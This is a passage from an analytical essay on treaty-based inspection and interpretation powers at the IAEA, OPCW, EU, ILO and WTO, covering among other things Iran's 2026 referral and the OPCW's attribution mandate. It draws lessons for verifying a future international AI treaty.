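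### Access that lasted as long as the bargain

The agency's position on the Additional Protocol was much weaker. Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 and began to apply it before parliament had ratified it. Iran stopped applying it in February 2006, after the agency's board voted to report the country to the Security Council. Since Iran had never brought the protocol into force, the agency could ask Iran to continue but had no right under the protocol to require it.

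Iran applied the protocol again from January 2016, this time under a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The deal gave inspectors more authority than any safeguards agreement did. They could follow uranium from the mine onwards, watch the workshops that made centrifuge parts and install electronic monitors in the enrichment plants. The deal also limited disputes over access to undeclared sites to 24 days. If Iran refused a visit, a commission of the deal's parties could tell it to give access. Five of the commission's eight votes were enough, so the Western members, including the European Union, could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

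Iran accepted this in return for relief from sanctions. Security Council resolution 2231, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), provided for the Council's earlier resolutions on Iran to end once the agency had reported on Iran's first steps. President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran allowed the monitoring to continue for almost three more years, then ended both the extra measures and its use of the protocol in February 2021. The inspectors lost their widest access through no fault of their own, after one government left the bargain that access depended on.

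The ordinary safeguards agreement remained in force. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at several sites Iran had never declared, and from 2019 they used the agreement to demand an explanation. Iran's answers did not satisfy them.

### The finding, the reminder and the referral

The board took four decisions on Iran between June 2025 and September 2026.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
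|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Told Iran to comply fully and cooperate | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Recalled the finding and demanded information on Iran's uranium | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The board therefore made its finding in 2025, based on the old questions about undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's conduct after the bombing, but the resolution of that month, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), only repeats the 2025 finding.

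Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants the day after the finding, and the United States soon joined in. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July 2025 an Iranian law suspending their access came into force, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2025). By November the inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged plants but to none of the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and in the three months before the September vote the inspectors could not carry out any inspections. Before the first attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The agency does not know how much of it survives.

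The IAEA's Statute requires the board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. The board found Syria non-compliant and reported it in the same resolution, but it waited fifteen months after its finding on Iran to make the report. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the sponsors' speech introducing the referral, admits that the board repeatedly put off reporting Iran to give it time to change course. Because the Statute sets no deadline, members could treat the duty to report as optional.

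Russia, China and Niger voted against the referral. In *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), published by Iran's mission in Vienna, the three countries said the referral lacked a legal basis. They called the 2025 finding politically motivated and blamed it for opening the way to the attacks, but they did not name a clause of the Statute that a referral would break. Iran's ambassador was more specific. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) told the board that non-compliance requires credible and verifiable evidence, and that the agency had never established that Iran diverted nuclear material. But the board had found that Iran failed to cooperate over undeclared material, which is a breach in itself. The safeguards agreement also lets the board report a state when the agency cannot verify that nothing has been diverted. If the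 agreement required proof of diversion, a government could avoid being reported by keeping inspectors out.

### Could Iran have let the inspectors in?

Najafi's other defence was that the attacks had made safe access to the bombed plants "materially impossible". He relied on two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 61 excuses a state when something indispensable for carrying out a treaty has disappeared or been destroyed, but it allows only a suspension if the obstacle is temporary. Article 62 covers an unforeseen change of circumstances so fundamental that it transforms the obligations still to be performed. International judges have been reluctant to accept either excuse, and in 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected both when Hungary invoked them to get out of a treaty on dams on the Danube.

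Inspectors faced real danger in Iran. American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in the week of the vote, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), and the agency itself had thought the country too dangerous for its staff. Iran's case for keeping inspectors out was strong during the weeks of heavy bombing but weaker by September, when the agency was saying that no technical or safety reason kept them away and that they could return at short notice.

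The argument also does not explain why Iran withheld information. A government can report how much uranium it has, or where a new plant is, without letting anyone into a damaged building. Iran might well fear that such a report would help its enemies choose targets, but it could still disclose the information despite that risk. On 24 September its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that the obstacle was at least partly political.

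### The Security Council in 2006 and 2026

In February 2006 the board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China in favour. That July the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, a duty found in neither the NPT nor Iran's safeguards agreement, and in December it imposed the first of several rounds of sanctions. Iran kept enriching and gave inspectors less access than before. The sanctions probably helped bring Iran to the negotiations that produced the 2015 deal, so the Council's pressure may have improved access, but only after almost a decade.

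In 2026 the Council could not agree on whether it was still dealing with the matter. Western governments hold that the old resolutions came back into force in September 2025, under a clause of resolution 2231 that let a party to the deal restore them. Russia and China consider that step void and say that the Council's involvement ended when resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. The day after the referral, they opposed reviving the committee that oversees the sanctions, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

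The director-general, Rafael Grossi, asked for immediate access when the Council met on 27 October. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic because of the Russian and Chinese vetoes. On 19 November Iran rejected unlimited inspections while military threats continued, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Najafi said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim.

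### What better drafting could change

When Iran dropped the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring, the agency had no legal power to make Iran continue with them. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this by making access to undeclared data centres a condition of membership, though some states might then not join.

They could also make it harder for officials and members to leave a power unused, as Amano did with special inspections and the board did for fifteen months with its report on Iran. The treaty could require the director-general to request an inspection once a state had ignored questions for a fixed number of days, and set the board a deadline for reporting a refusal. A state could then no longer complain that the agency had singled it out. But the board could not wait when negotiations looked promising, and its members might avoid finding a breach if they then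 had to report it.

The board used its power to refer Syria to the Security Council in 2011 and Iran in 2026, but governments with vetoes made sure that little followed. A clearer inspection clause would have done little to change that. If an AI agency also had to rely on the Security Council, it would face the same obstacle over a hidden data centre in the United States or China, since both have a veto.

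## The chemical weapons inspectorate: naming the attacker by majority vote

In November 2017 a Russian veto in the Security Council ended an international investigation into who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. In June 2018 a majority of states got around the veto by voting to give the job to the secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague. The OPCW's founding treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, does not mention identifying attackers. It does expressly allow any member to demand an inspection of almost any site in another member's territory, but as far as anyone knows, no state has done so.

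### What the Convention provides

The Convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 members. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Under *Article VIII*, the principal organ is the Conference of the States Parties, where each member has one vote. The Conference should decide matters of substance by consensus where it can. If there is still no consensus after a 24-hour delay, it can decide them by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. An Executive Council of 41 states supervises the secretariat, which employs the inspectors.

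Most inspections check declared stockpiles and chemical plants, but the Convention also provides for investigations of alleged use. Inspectors may visit any area that an attack could have affected, take samples, and interview victims, witnesses and doctors. In the treaty text published by the OPCW, only one sentence, in an annex, bears on the attacker's identity. It requires inspectors to include in their report any information they collect that might help to identify the origin of the weapons. The treaty neither requires nor forbids them to look for the attacker.

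Members could have tried to settle the matter by amending the Convention, but one negative vote at an amendment conference defeats a proposal, so Russia could have blocked an amendment as easily as it blocked the Security Council.

### How the joint investigation ended

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Other states removed and destroyed about 1,300 tons of Syria's chemical agents, but the attacks continued (Meier 2018, *Chemical Weapons Attacks*). In 2014 the OPCW's director-general set up a Fact-Finding Mission, which established whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them.

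The Security Council filled that gap in August 2015 with a joint team from the UN and the OPCW, and ordered Syria to give it access. The team held Syrian government forces responsible for four attacks, including the use of sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and blamed the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard agent. Russia, Syria and Iran called the team's reports biased. Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate in October 2017, and the following month it cast two more vetoes within 24 hours, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights organization.

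Russia blamed the United States. Interfax's *Russian official accuses U.S. of killing OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism for Syria* (2017) quotes Georgy Kalamanov, a deputy industry minister, as saying that Washington had blocked a rival draft from Russia, China and Bolivia. That draft would also have extended the mandate, so the dispute was, at least formally, about the terms on which the team would continue.

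### The vote of June 2018

In March 2018 someone poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed Russia. At the end of May, Britain and ten other states asked for a special session of the Conference. In the UK government's *Foreign Secretary's speech at the OPCW special conference of the States Parties*, Boris Johnson presented the British proposal as filling the gap the joint team had left. The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, had already backed the idea, arguing nothing in the Convention ruled out such a role.

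The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records that Russia and eight other states voted against even the agenda. The Conference rejected five amendments, and Russia and China withdrew their own draft. On 27 June the British text passed by 82 votes to 24. India and South Africa voted against it, along with Russia, China, Iran and Syria. According to the Synergia Foundation's *OPCW*, India's ambassador objected that the text would give the director-general "unprecedented and unchecked powers".

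Another 26 states abstained. The OPCW does not count abstentions as votes, so the proposal needed 71 of the 106 votes cast and received 82. If abstentions had counted, it would have needed 88 of 132 and failed, although some abstainers might then have voted differently. Russia complained that the 82 states voting for the proposal were fewer than half the membership. That November it asked for a change in how the Conference counts votes, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. Meier notes that members usually decided by consensus and had never made so radical a change by majority vote.

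Under the decision, the secretariat would identify the perpetrators in Syrian cases where the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or probably used and the joint team had not reported. Elsewhere, the director-general could help a state identify the perpetrators of an attack on its own territory if it asked. The secretariat gained no new right to enter any country.

### Was it an amendment in disguise?

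The supporters' legal argument began with the Convention's aim of completely excluding the use of chemical weapons, which is hard to achieve if attackers remain anonymous. The Conference may decide any question related to the Convention, and it must review compliance and promote the treaty's purpose. The secretariat must carry out the functions that the Conference delegates to it, and its inspectors already have to report what they learn about a weapon's origin. Supporters concluded that the Conference could tell the secretariat to identify attackers, and that this needed only the ordinary two-thirds majority. The preamble to the OPCW's decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), cites these clauses.

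Speaking for Russia, Kalamanov (2018) rejected this reasoning in *On the Results of the Vote on the British Draft Decision*. He argued that the Convention gives no organ a mandate to assign blame, and that the Conference cannot create that mandate by its own decision, so members would have to amend the treaty. He added that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attributing an attack is an important part of that power. Ecuador argued more cautiously that any decision that might amount to an amendment should have everyone's agreement.

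Orakhelashvili (2020) made the fullest legal case against the decision in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, concluding that it was ultra vires. He argued that verification is about whether a state possesses chemical weapons and has declared them truthfully, while attribution is about its conduct in a conflict. In his view, the Conference might at most have created its own body to attribute attacks, but it could not give the task to a technical and advisory secretariat. He also pointed out that a two-thirds majority does not make an unlawful decision lawful, as the International Court of Justice held in the World Health Organization's nuclear weapons case.

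The distinction between possession and conduct is hard to sustain. The Convention bans use as well as possession, and one part of its annex covers investigations of alleged use. Judging whether a member has obeyed the ban requires deciding whether it carried out the attack, so the Conference's duty to review compliance must cover that question. The treaty also lets the Conference delegate functions to the secretariat, and it does not limit those functions to technical ones. These provisions make the case different from the WHO's request, which concerned the legality of weapons rather than the organization's own work on health.

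The opponents have a better argument about the step from a weapon's origin to its user. Chemical analysis might show that sarin came from a government's stockpile, but rebels could have stolen it. Inspectors who name the attacker therefore have to make a judgement that the annex does not require. Under the rest of the Convention, the secretariat gathers facts, and governments decide what they mean through the Council and the Conference. Meier, who supported the decision, accepted that it changed this division of work and risked drawing the staff into political disputes. In VCDNP's *Angela Kane Interviewed about OPCW's New Attribution Right* (2018), Kane, a former head of the UN's disarmament office, said that the secretariat was entering "a very political sphere". But the secretariat's findings are not binding, and governments still decide how to respond.

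The objection about the Security Council is weaker. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar claim of exclusive authority in the peacekeeping case of 1962, and naming an attacker does not coerce anyone. Even Orakhelashvili accepted that establishing liability is not reserved to the Council. His remaining point was the practical one that the Council could order a government to admit investigators and the OPCW could not.

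On balance, the supporters had the stronger case, because the new task served a duty the treaty already gave the Conference. No court has ruled on the question. The Conference or the Council may ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorizes it, but Russia and China instead proposed that a working group of member states assess the decision's legality. In November 2018, the members defeated attempts to reverse the decision.

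### The budget and the first findings

The opponents also fought the decision through the budget. The Russian Federation (2019) objected to a budget increase of 2.4 million euros for what it called illegitimate purposes, when members had agreed to keep spending level and technical help for developing countries was short of money. The Conference adopted the budget by 99 votes to 27, according to a British ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2018). Voluntary contributions were to cover about 1.3 million euros more. These sums were small compared with the cost of UN peacekeeping in the Congo, so the supporters could cover them much more easily if others refused to pay. A member that fell two years behind on its contributions would also lose its vote, as at the UN.

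The new Investigation and Identification Team reported directly to the director-general. It was fully operational by July 2019, according to Al-Bab's *Political pressures expected as new team starts investigating chemical attacks in Syria* (2019). Syria denied it access, so it relied on samples, interviews, satellite images and other evidence it could obtain without entering the country.

In April 2020 the team reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah on three days in March 2017. A criminal trial requires stronger proof. But Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) points out that the secretariat had never before formally accused a member of violating the treaty. Later reports held Syrian forces responsible for chlorine attacks at Saraqib and Douma in 2018, and the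 Islamic State group for a mustard attack at Marea in 2015. The finding against the Islamic State group is some evidence against the charge that the team existed only to condemn the Syrian government.

### Syria loses its vote and gets it back

In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks. It also criticized Syria for refusing to cooperate with the team, saying that a 2013 Security Council resolution required Syria to do so, according to HSToday. Syria did not comply, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organization. France had proposed the suspension on behalf of 46 countries, and it passed by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, the Oman Observer reported.

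The Convention expressly allows the Conference to suspend a member's rights for failing to correct a breach, but not to expel the member. The suspension therefore had a firmer legal basis than the investigation that led to it. An unwritten power can gain practical force this way, because a secretariat that can only publish findings may still supply the evidence for penalties that the treaty does provide.

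Opposition had fallen from 24 votes in 2018 to 15. Some of the change may reflect the evidence against Syria, since a government could vote to punish a poison gas attack and still doubt that the secretariat should have named the attacker. Both votes also passed only because abstentions were not counted. In the later vote, the 87 states in favor made up less than two thirds of the 136 that voted or abstained.

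L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension largely symbolic. In November 2023 the Conference went further, recommending that states restrict exports of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Watchdog Votes to Curb Chemical Exports to Syria* reported. Neither step led Bashar al-Assad's government to disclose its weapons.

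After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government opened sites and records to the OPCW. Newsday (2026) reports that the government was willing to destroy stockpiles its predecessor had hidden. On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal from Qatar. The 2021 decision had required the director-general to report first that Syria had completed everything the Council demanded. The Council instead cited a "significant change in circumstances", according to DW. SNHR (2026) stresses that the decision neither certifies Syria's declaration as complete nor affects anyone's criminal responsibility for the attacks.

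Members agreed about Syria's vote but not about the power to name attackers. In November 2025 the Russian Federation (2025) said it still did not recognize attribution at the OPCW as legitimate. It also complained that members had ignored calls to discuss the mandate of the Office of Special Missions, which the director-general had set up in connection with this work. Such persistent protests make it hard to claim that practice has established that the parties agree on what the Convention means. The protests have not stopped the secretariat from using the power, because it has staff, money and the support of a majority.

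An AI agency could follow the same course if its treaty let two thirds of the members present and voting decide substantive matters. That majority could instruct the secretariat to find out who had trained a dangerous model, using satellite images, records of chip sales and the testimony of former employees.

### The challenge inspection

If a member suspects another of breaking the Convention, *Article IX* lets it request a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" on the other's territory, whether declared or not. The accused state must admit the inspectors and may receive as little as 12 hours' notice before they arrive at its border. Unlike the nuclear inspectorate's special inspection, this procedure does not require the director-general to decide whether the suspicion is strong enough.

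The voting rule also favours inspection. An inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of all Executive Council members (31 of 41) vote to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Under Article IX the Council can only stop an inspection, although *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of lessons for AI, says that a member asks the Council to launch one.

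Suppose that 20 Council members oppose an inspection, 15 support it and the rest abstain. If the Council had to approve inspections by its usual two-thirds majority, the request would fail, because it would need 28 votes in favour. Under Article IX the inspection goes ahead, because blocking it takes 31 votes.

The accused state still has some protection. It negotiates with the inspectors over what they may see at the site, and it can cover equipment, log off computers or limit how many buildings the inspectors may choose to enter. It must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the state agrees to extend it. An accuser that abuses the procedure may have to pay some of the cost.

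Gade (2013), a former chief inspector, called the challenge inspection the most significant aspect of the Convention, but governments have not used it, even when they openly accused each other. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, noted that in the Convention's first five years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba accused the United States, but nobody requested a challenge inspection. Britain did not request one in Russia after the Salisbury attack either.

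Tucker gave several reasons. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal intelligence and endanger its sources, and the accused state may demand an inspection in return. Some members regarded any request as an abuse of political power. The accuser also risks embarrassment, because inspectors are unlikely to find filled munitions at a site whose owner has had time to clean up. Several countries, including Britain, India and Brazil, held practice inspections, but these used teams of about ten people, and a large military or industrial site might need many more. Tucker warned that a badly conducted first inspection could damage the whole system, and some officials feared that the procedure would lose credibility if nobody used it soon.

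These risks help explain why members preferred a disputed power that the Convention does not mention to challenge inspections, which it expressly provides for. The 82 states that voted for attribution in 2018 shared the political risk, and the secretariat would make the accusation. A state that requests a challenge inspection has to make the accusation itself. The Convention makes it very difficult for other governments to block such an inspection, but it does not reduce the risk of requesting one.

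An AI treaty could apply the three-quarters rule to undeclared data centres. But if American intelligence found one in China, Washington would have to consider whether it wanted China requesting inspections of American companies' most advanced computing sites.

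## Judges and expert committees that read treaties broadly: the EU, the ILO and the WTO

No court has ruled on whether the chemical weapons inspectorate may name attackers, so its members contested the question through votes and budgets. In the European Union, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Trade Organization (WTO), judges or independent lawyers routinely interpret the treaties, and in each case some members thought they had read too much into the text. The EU's judges kept most of the authority they claimed. In May 2026, the International Court of Justice confirmed the ILO expert committee's most disputed reading. The WTO's appeal court has had no judges since 2020 because the United States blocked the appointment of replacements.

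### The EU: from making rules to making treaties

The EU began as the European Economic Community, which six states founded by the Treaty of Rome in 1957. The treaty expressly let the Community make agreements with outside countries on trade and on association, a form of close partnership. It also gave the Community power over transport, but did not mention transport agreements with outside countries. In 1969 the Council, made up of the member governments, adopted a regulation limiting how long lorry and bus drivers could work without rest. The six governments were also negotiating a European Road Transport Agreement (ERTA) on the same subject with other countries, and in March 1970 they agreed to conclude it themselves. The European Commission, the Community's executive, thought that concluding the agreement was now the Community's job and sued the Council.

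In its ERTA judgment of March 1971, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg held that the Community's power to make international agreements could come not only from the treaty's express words but also from its other provisions and from rules adopted under them. The judges concluded that once the Community had common rules, its members could no longer make agreements with outsiders that affected those rules, whether individually or together. Otherwise, a government could promise a neighbouring country outside the Community that drivers may work ten hours when a Community rule allows only eight, and it could not comply with both on the same road.

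The ERTA judgment gave the Community a power and took the same power away from its members. This went further than the International Court of Justice had gone in 1949 over injured UN staff, when it let a victim's own government keep its right to claim alongside the UN. Advocate General Alain Dutheillet de Lamothe, who advised the European Court of Justice on ERTA, had recommended the opposite, arguing that the drafters meant to limit the Community's external powers to those listed in the treaty.

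The Commission nevertheless lost the case. The talks had started years before the regulation, and the judges thought that changing negotiators so late might wreck them, so they let the governments finish. The governments had little to protest about in 1971 because they got the result they wanted, although the principle bound them from then on. They eventually accepted a version of the ERTA rule in writing when every member ratified the Lisbon Treaty, which added it to the EU's founding treaties in 2009.

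An AI agency that could make binding safety rules for its members' data centres might similarly claim that members could no longer agree on different rules with outsiders, but it would need a court that members had to obey.

### A clause for filling gaps

The drafters of the Treaty of Rome expected it to have gaps. Article 235 allowed the Council, by unanimous vote, to take "the appropriate measures" if action proved necessary to attain one of the Community's objectives and the treaty had not provided the powers. Governments used the clause sparingly until 1972, when they agreed at a summit in Paris to use it much more widely. They then relied on it to create a regional development fund and to protect wild birds, among other things. In 1987 a treaty amendment gave the Community express powers over regional development and the environment, which partly formalized what the members were already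 doing.

Each government had a veto, so none could complain that the others had forced such a measure on it. But ministers could commit their country to something that its parliament had not approved when it ratified the treaty. Article 352, the current version of the clause, requires the European Parliament's consent and makes the Commission draw national parliaments' attention to each proposal. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that the German government cannot vote for a measure under Article 352 until the national parliament has passed a law approving it.

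The Court of Justice limited the clause in 1996. The Council had asked whether the Community could join the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty with its own court in Strasbourg. Germany, Italy and other governments thought Article 235 allowed this, but Britain, France and others disagreed. In Opinion 2/94 the judges held that the clause could fill gaps within the treaty's general framework but could not widen it. They reasoned that joining would place the Community under another system of human rights supervision, a change of constitutional importance that required a treaty amendment.

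The members made that amendment in the Lisbon Treaty, which says the EU shall join the convention. In December 2014 the Court of Justice rejected the draft terms for joining, partly because they threatened its exclusive role in interpreting EU law. The EU has still not joined. The judges had good legal grounds in 1996, but the later ruling shows why a court that enforces the limits of an organization's powers is not neutral when its own powers are at stake.

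States that lose a vote in the Council can also ask the Court of Justice to annul the result. In 1998 a majority outvoted Germany on a directive banning almost all tobacco advertising. The EU had no power to harmonize health law, so the majority relied on the EU's power to remove obstacles to trade between members. The judges annulled the directive in 2000, because a ban on advertising on posters or café parasols did nothing to help trade. The EU then passed a narrower ban, limited mainly to media that cross borders, and Germany challenged it but lost in 2006. Members of the UN or the nuclear inspectorate have no comparable remedy.

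### The German court and the bond purchases

Germany's Constitutional Court has never accepted that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. It argued in 1993 that the EU has only the powers that the German parliament transferred by approving the treaties. If an EU institution acts outside those powers, Germany never consented to the act, so German officials may not carry it out. The Court of Justice answers that it alone can declare an EU act invalid, since otherwise the same rule might be valid in France and void in Germany. Both positions are internally consistent, because the German court derives the EU's authority from national constitutions and the Court of Justice derives it from the treaties.

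In 2010 the German court said it would treat an EU act as beyond the EU's powers only if the breach was obvious and shifted significant power to the EU, and only after the Court of Justice had had a chance to rule. These conditions made a clash between the two courts seem unlikely.

The clash was over bond purchases by the European Central Bank (ECB). From March 2015 the ECB and the national central banks bought about two trillion euros of government bonds to raise inflation, which was close to zero. The treaties put the ECB in charge of monetary policy but leave economic policy mainly to governments. A group of German citizens argued that buying on this scale kept governments solvent and was therefore economic policy. The German court referred the question to the Court of Justice, which upheld the programme in December 2018.

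On 5 May 2020 the German judges held by seven to one that this ruling was "simply not comprehensible". They complained that the Court of Justice had accepted the ECB's monetary aim without asking whether the ECB had weighed it against the effects on savers, house prices and public debt. They declared the ruling and the ECB's decisions ultra vires, the first time they had done this to an EU act. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part in the purchases unless the ECB showed within three months that they were proportionate.

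The ECB did not regard itself as answerable to a national court, so it avoided replying to the Constitutional Court. Its governing council discussed the proportionality of the purchases at its June meeting and published an account of the discussion. It also let the Bundesbank pass internal documents to the German government and parliament. In July the parliament declared itself satisfied, and the Bundesbank went on buying. In 2021 the court rejected a request to enforce its judgment more strictly.

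The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany in June 2021 for defying the Court of Justice. It closed them that December, after the German government formally recognized the primacy of EU law and promised to do what it could to prevent a repetition. A government cannot promise much on behalf of independent judges, so the question of principle is still open. The ECB kept its programme but had to explain it better. As in the Kadi case over UN sanctions, the objecting court had leverage because the organization needed institutions under that court's authority to carry out its decisions.

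### A right to strike that the text does not mention

The ILO writes labour conventions, which its 187 member states may ratify. Employers' and workers' representatives vote in its main organs alongside governments. On the Governing Body, which runs the organization between its annual conferences, governments have 28 seats and employers and workers have 14 each. Convention No. 87, adopted in 1948, protects the freedom to form and join trade unions and employers' organizations, but it does not mention strikes. All but 29 of the ILO's members have ratified it, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026).

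The ILO's Governing Body appoints a Committee of Experts, currently 20 people who serve as individuals, to examine governments' reports on how they apply the conventions. The committee cannot give binding rulings. Under Article 37 of the ILO's constitution, questions about the meaning of a convention go to the International Court of Justice. But the experts can hardly judge whether a country complies with a convention without deciding what it requires.

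The ILO's committee of experts arrived at the right to strike gradually, as the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) recounts. In 1959 the committee saw only "a possibility" that banning strikes might conflict with the convention. In 1973 it called a general ban a considerable restriction on what unions could do for their members, and in 1983 it found such a ban incompatible with the principles of freedom of association. By 1992 it had found the right in Article 3, which lets unions organize their "activities" and formulate their programmes. The committee never announced that it was adding a right, and because each statement went only a little further than the last, opponents had no obvious moment to object.

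Employers began to object openly in 1989. The end of the Cold War may explain the timing, since Western employers had less reason to complain while the ILO was criticizing communist governments, such as Poland's, for suppressing unions. According to Wolters Kluwer's summary, employers argued that the experts had exceeded their authority because the convention does not mention strikes, the papers from its drafting describe it as dealing only with freedom of association, and the member states never formally approved the committee's reading.

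### The employers' revolt and the vote of 2023

The employers could not vote down the experts' comments, which do not need a vote, but they could obstruct the committee that follows up on them. Every year this committee of governments, employers and workers picks some of the worst cases from the experts' report and questions the governments concerned in public. In June 2012 the employers refused to discuss any case that involved Convention No. 87 or a right to strike. The employers and workers could not agree on a list of cases, so the committee examined none that year, not even those unrelated to strikes.

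The employers won part of what they wanted. Since 2012 the second committee has left the right to strike out of its conclusions on Convention No. 87. The experts kept their interpretation but accepted in a 2014 statement that their opinions were non-binding. They also insisted that their work required them to "determine the legal scope, content and meaning" of the conventions. The Governing Body welcomed the statement by consensus.

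In July 2023 the workers asked the Governing Body to send the dispute to the International Court of Justice. According to the ILO's *Introductory Note* (2023), 36 governments supported them. The workers had drafted one question on whether Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike, and a second on whether the Committee of Experts was competent to say so and to specify the limits of the right. The second question was dropped from the draft before the vote. On 10 November the Governing Body approved the first by 33 votes to 21, with 2 abstentions.

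The employers wanted the ILO's annual conference to negotiate a new standard on strikes instead, which would have given them a vote on its contents. The Governing Body declined the next day to put this on the 2024 agenda. In *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue to Define the Scope*, the International Organisation of Employers said that employers acknowledged the right to strike but wanted to negotiate its limits with workers and governments. The dispute was therefore largely about who would write the detailed rules, such as whether nurses or air traffic controllers may strike.

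### The answer from The Hague

On 21 May 2026, the International Court of Justice held by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike. The majority began with the ordinary meaning of the words. Unions exist to defend workers' interests, the convention lets them organize their activities, and a strike is an activity that serves this purpose. The convention allows special rules for the army and the police but contains no exception for strikes. The judges found the drafting papers inconclusive, because the discussion in 1947 and 1948 had mostly concerned strikes by public officials.

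The opinion is also the International Court of Justice's clearest recent statement on practice that a minority of parties opposes. A significant majority of the parties had accepted the experts' reading over the years, but several had challenged it. The Court held that this opposition prevented it from finding a subsequent practice that established the parties' agreement. The experts' statements could not establish that agreement by themselves, because they are not the conduct of states. The judges used the majority's practice and the experts' statements only as supplementary evidence, to confirm a conclusion they had already reached from the text. By the same reasoning, the chemical weapons inspectorate's practice of naming attackers could still count as supplementary evidence despite Russia's protests.

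The majority was less careful when it turned to other treaties. One of the UN's two main human rights covenants expressly protects the right to strike, and nearly all the parties to Convention No. 87 have joined it. The judges inferred from this that the parties shared a "common understanding" of Convention No. 87. Yet four of those parties, Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland, had told the Court in this case that the convention contained no such right. A state can accept a right to strike in one treaty and deny that another treaty includes it. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, agrees with the outcome, because freedom of association would mean little without strikes, but argues that the Court's reasoning should have been more consistent with state consent.

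The dissenters thought the outcome was wrong too. *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (Mishra, 2026) reports that Peter Tomka of Slovakia read the convention as protecting how unions are formed and run internally, but not specific forms of economic pressure. Xue Hanqin of China called the opinion "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation".

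The judges left open what authority the Committee of Experts has. Some participants had asked them to decide this, but the judges noted that the Governing Body had deliberately removed the question and refused to put it back. They said only that they may give "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies but need not follow them. Vogt, a lawyer for a workers' rights organization, goes further in *The ICJ upholds a right to strike under Convention No. 87*, writing that the opinion affirms the committee's competence to interpret the convention and comprehensively rejects the charge that it exceeded its mandate. The opinion does help the committee, because a body whose main conclusion the Court has confirmed is hard to dismiss. But the Court could agree with that conclusion without deciding whether the committee had the authority to impose it, and nobody had claimed that the committee's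 comments were binding.

The Court also declined to define the content or limits of the right, which the employers most wanted to stop the experts from defining. The Governing Body was due to consider next steps at its November 2026 session. It is arguable whether the opinion is binding. Advisory opinions normally are not, but the ILO's constitution sends disputes to the Court "for decision", and the Governing Body stressed those words when it voted in 2023.

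A government that dislikes the result can refuse to ratify Convention No. 87, give notice to leave it at ten-year intervals, or do nothing. Wolters Kluwer cites a trade union survey that found restrictions or bans on strikes in 131 countries in 2025, 87 per cent of those it covered. Decades of expert comments have built up a legal right to strike that courts in Europe and Latin America cite, but many governments that ratified the convention have carried on as before.

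Something similar could happen under an AI treaty that required members to ensure "adequate" safety testing and appointed a panel of specialists to review their reports. The panel would have to decide what "adequate" meant. If it first suggested, then recommended and finally expected tests for a particular dangerous ability, after ten years the members might have a detailed standard they had never voted on.

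### The WTO: judges whom one member could refuse to replace

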